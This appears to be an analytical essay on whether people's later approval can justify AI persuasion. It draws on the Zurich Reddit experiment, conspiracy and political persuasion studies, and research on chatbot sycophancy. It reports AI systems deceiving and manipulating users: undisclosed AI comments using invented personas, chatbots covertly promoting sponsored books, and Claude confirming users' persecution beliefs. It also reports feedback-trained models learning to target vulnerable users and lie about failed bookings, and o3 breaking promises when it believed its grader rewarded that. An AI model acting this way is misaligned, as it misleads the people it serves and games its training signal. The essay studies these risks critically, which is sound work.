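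The researchers contacted the moderators on March 17, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told users on April 26. The researchers argued that people come to the forum to ask for arguments against their views, that disclosure would have made the study impossible, and that they had checked every comment for harm. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but thought the subject was important enough to justify doing so. In their summary, written while the experiment was still running, they promised to disclose it properly afterwards. That plan makes most sense if they expected users to accept the experiment once they knew its purpose.

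The moderators did not accept it, and complained to the university and asked it to block publication. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025), they wrote that nobody visits the forum to debate an AI or to be experimented on. One of them told Retraction Watch that the forum is happy to help researchers who ask first. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief lawyer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level".

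The university had formally warned the lead researcher, but at first it defended publication, saying the findings were important and the risks minimal. Within days the researchers decided not to publish. They apologised again, this time for the discomfort they had caused, and said they had permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. Retraction Watch later learned that the university's ethics committee had made recommendations that the researchers didn't follow.

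So fewer people approved afterwards than expected, though we can't tell how many fewer. The people who respond to an announcement like this are often the angriest, and not everyone objected. Of the readers who commented on Retraction Watch's article, one thought it made no difference whether an AI had written the arguments, and another thought the results were worth the possible harm. The most relevant opinions are those of the posters who gave the AI accounts a delta, but no one has published a survey of them. The analysis included about 70 of these posters, if the three groups were equally large. The way users found out may also have affected their reactions. Milgram's participants read his own case for his experiment, while the forum's users read an announcement from moderators who called this one "unauthorized" in the first sentence.

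A third reader of the article, borrowing an idea from the ethicist Sissela Bok, suggested that the researchers could have asked the forum's members beforehand whether they would accept deceptive research there in general. This is close to Milgram's presumptive consent, and asking wouldn't have revealed which comments were fake. The reader suspected that most members would have said no.

### How strong the effects are, and how long they last

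The best-known experiments on AI persuasion tested whether an AI could talk people out of conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100, then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against the theory and responded to the evidence they had given. A control group discussed something unrelated. The researchers told everyone they were talking to an AI.

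The conversations reduced belief by about 20% on average, and belief did not change significantly in the following two months. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false.

In 2026 the journal *Science* issued an expression of concern about the paper, after Costello and colleagues found inconsistencies in their dataset (Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). In September they released corrected data, with 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of 2,190. The 20% reduction and its persistence remained in the corrected data. *Just the Facts* (2026) found the same basic effect, with average belief falling from 80.5 to 65.9 after a conversation with AI and by 1.4 points in the control group.

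The persistence may come more from learning facts than from talking with an AI. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) compared AI conversations about common misconceptions with reading a textbook. Ten days later, the people who had talked to the AI believed the misconceptions less than those who had read the textbook. After two months, the 8-point difference between the groups was no longer statistically reliable, but both still believed the misconceptions less than people who had chatted with an AI about something else.

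Political opinions are less stable. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study so far, had 19 language models argue with 76,977 people in Britain about 707 political issues. The average set-up moved opinions by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, and the most persuasive one by an estimated 15.9. When the researchers contacted some participants again a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

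The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Instructions to use facts and evidence worked better than storytelling or appeals to moral values, and tailoring arguments to the person added less than a point. But the changes that made a model more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. In the most persuasive set-ups, about 30% of checkable claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

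The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but didn't persuade people any better. A model told to produce as many relevant facts as possible may make false claims because it runs out of true ones.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then compared AI with skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped to choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Of the people who started out opposed to a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with between 24% and 34% for the various groups of human persuaders.

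Nearly all of this had worn off when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

Someone who forecasts approval therefore has to specify when the person will be asked for it. A voter persuaded in March may have almost returned to her old opinion by December, and could then be annoyed that anyone changed her mind. She may also have acted on the new opinion in the meantime. In another of the 2026 experiments, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. Four and a half months later, neither had any detectable effect on a new donation decision, but the charity still had the money from the first one.

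### Why people approve of having been persuaded

Suppose a chatbot convinces a man that the moon landings were fake. He is glad of the conversation, and may well recommend the chatbot to friends, because he thinks it told him something true and important. A woman whom a chatbot talks out of the same theory is glad for the same reason, although only her new belief is true.

People who believe a claim think it is true, so they will usually see coming to believe it as an improvement. This approval isn't an effect of dissonance or of getting used to something. A forecast that someone will approve of being persuaded therefore adds very little to a forecast that the persuasion will work. The converted Bob was an invented case of this, and an experiment has since produced something similar with real people.

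In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans, in four experiments, to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued for or against it. In the first experiment, the AI was a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, and the researchers allowed it to lie.

| | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
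|---|---|---|
| Average change in belief (0 to 100) | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Strength of the AI's arguments (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 3.84 |
| How much of the information was new (1 to 10) | 6.15 | 5.14 |
| Tone, from adversarial to collaborative (−2 to 2) | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Increase in trust in AI (on a 1 to 7 scale) | 0.52 | 0.37 |

Across the first three experiments, a fact-check rated 91% of the participants' theories false and 2% true. The AI was about equally persuasive whether it argued for or against a theory, but people gave it better ratings when it argued for the theory. The ordinary version of GPT-4o got similar results, though one pooled comparison of ratings across all four experiments points the other way. The researchers suggest that people chose theories they found partly credible, so an AI that argued against one was challenging their judgement. A developer who trained a chatbot on these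 ratings would reward it for misleading people.

People also can't easily tell when an AI is misleading them. In the 2026 comparison with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that the persuader had made things up. People's feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

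A person can accept a conclusion and still object to how they were persuaded of it. A user of r/changemyview might still agree with the AI about teachers' pay but be furious that it had pretended to be a teacher. Later approval ought to cover the method as well, but people can only judge the method if they know what it was.

### Asking again after revealing the method

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) did ask people again after telling them. They had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a large catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot. They had picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored". With search, 22% of people chose a sponsored book, close to the 20% expected by chance. When the chatbot was instructed to promote those books, 61% chose one. It often worked by giving the other books dull descriptions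 or adding warnings about them. Only 22% of the people it tried to persuade noticed any bias.

Participants then chose between keeping the book and taking a dollar. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant difference between those the chatbot had tried to persuade and the rest. The researchers then revealed the purpose of the experiment, named the sponsored books and offered the choice again. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot, and by 1.2 points in the search group, a drop that could have been chance. So if 35 in every 100 people the chatbot had tried to persuade kept the book at first, about 30 still wanted it after the researchers told them.

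Salvi and colleagues fairly conclude that people largely stood by their choices, but a reader can be glad she chose a book and still think it was wrong to steer her towards it. The stakes were also small, and because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, the steering probably didn't lead people to worse ones. Someone who found out that a chatbot had steered her towards a worse mortgage might react much more strongly.

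The wording of the explanation may also have contributed more to the drop than what people learned from it. One group already knew most of what the explanation contained, because the researchers had warned them that the chatbot would promote some books and had labelled those books "Sponsored". The share of this group keeping their book still fell by the same 5 points. The explanation described the experiment as a study of manipulation by AI, which may have put people off.

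The conspiracy experiments came closer to testing whether people stay persuaded. In their first experiment, Costello and colleagues told people that the AI had misled them, then used a second AI conversation to correct its false claims. Belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. In the fourth experiment, corrections again reversed the effect of arguing for a conspiracy theory, while people who had heard the case against one kept their new view. The AI that argued against the theories did better on this check, although it hadn't been rated higher.

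But correction is only as good as the person or system doing it. After the second conversation, people were more sceptical than they had been before the first, so the second AI did more than undo the first one's effect. A dishonest corrector might have moved people just as far in the wrong direction.

Neither group of researchers asked whether it had been right to persuade people in this way. A study could do so by randomly varying whether an AI argues for something true or false, and whether it discloses what it is trying to do. The researchers would then explain everything to participants in neutral words, wait a few weeks, and ask whether they still believed the claim and, separately, whether the AI should have tried to persuade them like that. If people who were persuaded of something true still objected that the AI had hidden its aim, a good result would not be enough to predict that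 they would approve.

### Telling a correction from a deception

Because people may approve equally of being corrected and of being deceived, their approval isn't enough to tell the two apart. For conspiracy theories, an obvious alternative is to check whether what the AI said was true. In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues told the ordinary GPT-4o to persuade people using only accurate information. Arguing for a theory then raised belief by 4.6 points, down from 11.9 without that instruction. Arguing against one still lowered belief by 11 points, which was not significantly less than before. A rule like this can be applied before anyone is persuaded, so it doesn't depend on what people think afterwards.

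However, someone has to check the overall conclusion as well as each claim. In the quarter of conversations where the AI's claims were most accurate, it still raised belief in the theory it argued for by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment. The AI was paltering, like the shopping chatbots that misled customers with true statements. It picked out suspicious facts and left out the context that would have explained them.

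Some models have resisted this use without any special instruction. In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 nearly always argued for the theory when told to, but GPT-5.2 usually argued against it, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points. Newer models have since replaced all four, but the difference shows that a developer can build a capable model that is hard to use this way.

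Another possible test is whether the influence would still work if the person knew who was behind it and why. The conversations about conspiracy theories pass at least part of this test, because participants knew they were talking to an AI. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a short warning before a conversation gives people some protection, but disclosure made little difference to the readers choosing e-books. With the warning and the labels, 55% still chose a sponsored book, and the fall from 61% was not statistically significant. An AI can therefore pass this test while promoting books picked at random.

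Failing the test is more informative. If a comment about sexual violence persuades people because its author says she survived it, but the author is invented, they have relied on evidence that doesn't exist. An argument that paying physics teachers more would cause resentment among their colleagues is just as good or bad if a machine wrote it. The Zurich researchers could reasonably say this of many of their comments, but not of the invented survivor's, and it wouldn't excuse the profiling.

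The chance to reply is also not a reliable sign that persuasion was fair, although it seems fairer to let a participant ask "but what about the second plane?" and get a reply to her actual objection. In *Just the Facts*, a single message tailored to the person's beliefs reduced belief by about 10 points more than the control condition, compared with 13 for a full conversation. With political opinions, Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message, so letting people answer can also give the persuader more information to use.

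The AI's speed makes it harder for people to answer it well. In the comparison with expert debaters, the AI wrote replies of almost 300 words in under a second and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, or one every 23 seconds at the median length of 14 minutes. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. People would have a better chance to answer back if they could take a day to look up the claims and hear from someone on the other side, rather than only type a reply.

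What people are willing to say in public may also help to separate the two. In the fourth conspiracy experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After the AI had argued against the theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. Arguing for the theory had much less effect on posting, even with models that raised belief as much as other models lowered it. Perhaps people had doubts about their new belief, and those doubts didn't show in their ratings. But conspiracy theories are embarrassing to post about, and people might be just as reluctant to post an unpopular truth.

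Many of the opinions in the political studies, such as whether a country should raise a particular tax, can't be checked as true or false. *DeliberationBench* (2026) offers a standard for these by comparing the changes in people's views after they talk to a chatbot with the changes in earlier deliberative polls, in which a cross-section of the public studies an issue and discusses it before answering. If the chatbot moves people in roughly the direction that study and discussion did, its influence looks more acceptable. An advantage of this standard is that it doesn't depend on whether people are pleased to have been persuaded. But a chatbot could match the polls by telling lies that happened to push people the same way, so someone would still have to check what it told them.

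## Chatbot conversations that users approved and sometimes regretted

People often bring their own opinions to a chatbot and ask whether they are right, whereas researchers in the persuasion experiments told the AI what to argue for. Users can also press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, so chatbot companies have a large record of what people approved of at the time. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's records to find conversations that might have left people misinformed or acting against their own values, and to see how people rated those conversations. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

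### Distorted beliefs, value judgements and actions

Sharma and colleagues call a conversation *disempowering* to the extent that it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less true to their own values, or their actions less in line with those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could convince her that the land is scrub when endangered species live there, which is *reality distortion*. It could pressure her, without her noticing, into putting economic needs above the environment, which is *value judgement distortion*. Or she might understand the facts and want to protect the forest but, short of time, let the chatbot write a public comment that doesn't express her position, which is *action distortion*.

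The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone valued, so they mostly measured *potential* distortion, meaning that a conversation was of a kind that could lead to it. They compare this to a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what she knows about her health, and so could easily disempower her but might not do so. To find *actual* distortion, they looked for signs within the conversation, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting following the advice.

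The researchers analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, one Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another graded the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, but this is a fairly loose test because the scale has only four levels. The table combines their results with the rounded rates in Anthropic's own summary. The user ratings come from a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate.

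| | Severe potential | Signs of actual distortion | Ratings where potential was moderate or severe | Ratings where there were signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | 0.048% (1 in 2,100) | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | None found | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% (1 in 5,600) | Above average | Well below average |

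The researchers looked for actual distortion in moderate cases as well as severe ones, so the figure for actions can be slightly higher than the figure for severe potential. They found no actual distortion of value judgements in the December sample, but found some in the rated conversations.

These rates are low, but 0.048% of 1.5 million is about 720 conversations in one week's sample. The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

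### What people regretted

Sharma and colleagues describe a group of about 50 conversations in which users had sent messages that Claude drafted or coached, mostly to romantic interests, ex-partners and relatives. Many regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Some messages had led to rejection or a worse quarrel.

In another group of about 50, users had come to believe elaborate falsehoods, such as that intelligence agencies were watching them or that a dead person was alive and stalking them. Some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of these beliefs, and the consequences included financial losses and legal trouble. Most still held the beliefs and expressed no regret, and one thanked Claude for "saving the day".

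Anthropic's summary goes further than the evidence in stating that users tend to rate these conversations poorly when they appear to have acted on them. As Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, cases of action distortion were often identified by the user's regret, and someone who has just told Claude "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to press thumbs-up. A user who sent a drafted message and was delighted with the reply would probably not have counted as a case. So the low ratings don't show how often people who follow a chatbot's advice come to regret it.

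The high ratings for false beliefs have a similar weakness, because the signs that a user had adopted a belief included remarks like "you've opened my eyes". But the ratings still show that a company can't rely on low ratings to find these users.

### Why regret misses a false belief

Someone who sends a message can judge the results by standards she already had. Her ex blocks her number, or she rereads the message and it doesn't sound like her. Someone who has come to believe that his colleagues are spying on him is grateful for the warning, like the man whom a chatbot convinced that the moon landings were fake. If the man who fears his colleagues then drops a friend, he may see it as a lucky escape. He can't regret the conversation until he stops believing what the chatbot told him.

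The conversations can make that harder. Most of those with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs became more likely to do so as they went on. The most common cause was sycophantic validation. In the severe cases about persecution, Claude treated coincidences and technical glitches as proof, using words like "CONFIRMED", and users took each confirmation as further evidence.

Experience corrects some false beliefs. A traveller who believes a chatbot's wrong train time will discover the mistake at the station. But a conspiracy theory usually makes no prediction that can be checked this way, or its believers explain away the ones that fail.

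Regret isn't a perfect guide to actions either. A man who copies a chatbot's romantic messages word for word and gets a date has nothing to regret yet, even if the messages misrepresent him. A woman who sends an honest message ending a bad relationship may regret it that evening and be glad of it a month later. Someone whose values have shifted, like the converted Bob, is probably even less likely to feel regret.

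### What the ratings can't establish

People choose whether to rate a conversation, and probably do so more often when it was unusually good or bad. The rating also covers the whole conversation, so users may have liked the conversations with distorting potential because Claude was warm or gave them a lot of help. Nobody showed the same users a more careful answer for comparison. Topic doesn't seem to explain the result, since Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every domain.

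The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation. Someone who regrets a message a week later may start a new conversation or never mention it to Claude, so the researchers consider their rates of actual distortion a lower bound. The grading model could also overcount distortion. Other people's states of mind were the most common subject of potentially distorted beliefs, and a model reading one side of a quarrel can't check whether a partner is manipulative.

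Experiments provide some of the missing causal evidence. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People found the sycophantic chatbot more helpful than the others throughout, and felt increasingly understood by it. But by the end they were less satisfied with their real social interactions than people with the neutral chatbot, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The difference was small, the measure was exploratory, and the sycophantic chatbot's users spent no less time with other people.

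In a separate study by the same team, 500 people tried all three chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) similarly reports that people trusted sycophantic advice more and rated it higher, even though it made them less willing to repair a quarrel.

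### When approval becomes the training signal

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then widely used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

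Before release, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the update's behaviour felt slightly off, but the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the update based on the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Because OpenAI had changed several things at once, its account isn't enough to establish how much the thumbs ratings contributed to the sycophancy.

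Developers don't have to train on raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, and used the reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers to each. Its choices were disempowering about as often as answers picked without it. The reward model therefore didn't favour disempowering answers, as users' thumbs ratings seemed to, but it didn't make them less frequent either.

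In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained small open models using only thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and some of them gave better ratings if it encouraged them. Even when only 2% of users did this, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

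A company looking at averages could easily miss this. The model trained with 2% of such users scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. When the researchers had a similarly trained model write out its reasoning privately, it almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. A well-meaning paternalist would give the same justifications, though a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its answer.

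The researchers simulated the users and designed some of them to reward bad advice, so the result matters in practice only if some real users do the same. This is fairly plausible, given the thumbs-up ratings from people who had adopted false beliefs.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied a more general effect of training. A model's *grader* is the automated process that scores its answers. If the grader rewards what the developers want, a model trying to do what they want behaves exactly like one trying only to get a high score. To tell them apart, the researchers trained copies of OpenAI's o3 model on invented documents. Some copies learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and others learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain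 tool, though it could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader wanted the task finished | Broke it when it believed the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| From early in training | 40% | 24% |
| From late in training | 87% | 9% |

The model's beliefs about the grader made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 late in training. Tests of coding style showed a similar trend, but it was weaker and less certain in some settings.

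These versions of o3 had no safety training, and the grader was a program that scored code, so the experiment isn't direct evidence about models flattering users. But it is a reason to worry about replacing one rating with a better one. If a model has learned to pursue whatever its grader rewards, training it on users' later approval may lead it to pursue that approval by any means that work.

### What the remedies would catch

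After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The simplest way to measure long-term satisfaction is to ask people again later. In the small browser-extension study by Gebreegziabher and colleagues, people changed their minds mainly because they had tried the advice or checked it elsewhere. One participant followed a chatbot's recipe, needed YouTube to make sense of it, and got less food than she expected. Another read several papers after a conversation and raised his rating for accuracy.

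Delayed ratings should therefore catch broken code, bad recipes and many of the regretted messages, but what they catch depends on what triggers the second question. The browser extension sent it only after a related email arrived, so it would miss someone whose ex never wrote back. Homework made up 69% of the conversations it recorded, and relationship advice was rare, so the study provides little evidence about the conversations where Sharma and colleagues found most of the risk.

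A delayed rating wouldn't reveal the harm to the man who still believes that his colleagues are spying on him. It also wouldn't have revealed the effect of the sycophantic chatbot in the three-week experiment, because people kept rating it highly. Ibrahim and colleagues detected that effect by asking people how satisfied they were with the rest of their social lives.

Later approval can even reward bad advice. In another setting that Williams and colleagues used, simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good time at first and gave the chatbot higher ratings afterwards, so the chatbot learned to leave out the risks. The researchers admit this set-up was unrealistic. But RLHS, which trains on simulated hindsight, would have the same weakness if its simulation ended before the harm appeared.

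Measures of autonomy ask how the person used the advice instead of how much they liked it. *Beyond Feeling Better* (2026) proposes one for emotional conversations:

$$\operatorname{Aut}=\mathbb{E}_i[V_i\,\mathrm{Dir}_i\,\mathrm{Eval}_i]$$

$V$ stands for whether the person takes the advice voluntarily, $\mathrm{Dir}$ for whether their own goals direct the conversation, and $\mathrm{Eval}$ for whether they can assess, revise or reject what the chatbot suggests. The measure multiplies the three, so a zero on any of them makes the product zero. If each runs from 0 to 1, someone who willingly asks for help with her own goals but can no longer judge the messages she sends scores 1 × 1 × 0 = 0. Someone who relies on a chatbot every day can still score well if she keeps judging what it tells her.

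This would identify the man who copies every romantic message, even if he got his date and has no regrets. It would be less useful for someone with a false belief, because he consults Claude voluntarily to pursue his own investigation and may examine each answer closely against his other false beliefs.

A chatbot could also learn to score well on such a measure without improving its advice. The model that graded answers for Sharma and colleagues sometimes graded the same advice higher because it came with a phrase like "but you know best". A chatbot trained on those grades might learn simply to add the phrase.

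Filtering the training data has a similar problem. Williams and colleagues had another model remove harmful conversations before training, which often helped. Without the filter, a booking assistant learned to claim that failed bookings had gone through. Training with the filter stopped the lying, but the assistant talked users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A record of the failed booking would expose the lie, but the discouragement could pass for ordinary advice.

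Anthropic suggests watching for patterns across a user's conversations, since its safeguards mostly work on one exchange at a time. That would help with beliefs that grow over weeks and with people who ask Claude about every decision, though it means monitoring their most private conversations. Sharma and colleagues also suggest that assistants check in with users from time to time. Claude's constitution requires that people would, on reflection, endorse their reliance on Claude, and their answers would be some evidence of whether they do. But a man who thinks only Claude tells him the truth will say he endorses relying on it.

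When the harm is a false belief, someone other than the user has to check for it. A company usually can't find out whether a man's colleagues are following him, but it can check whether Claude had good reason to write "CONFIRMED", because the transcript contains everything Claude had to go on. If that was only the man's account of a few coincidences, Claude was wrong to claim certainty, however grateful he is and even if he turns out to be right.
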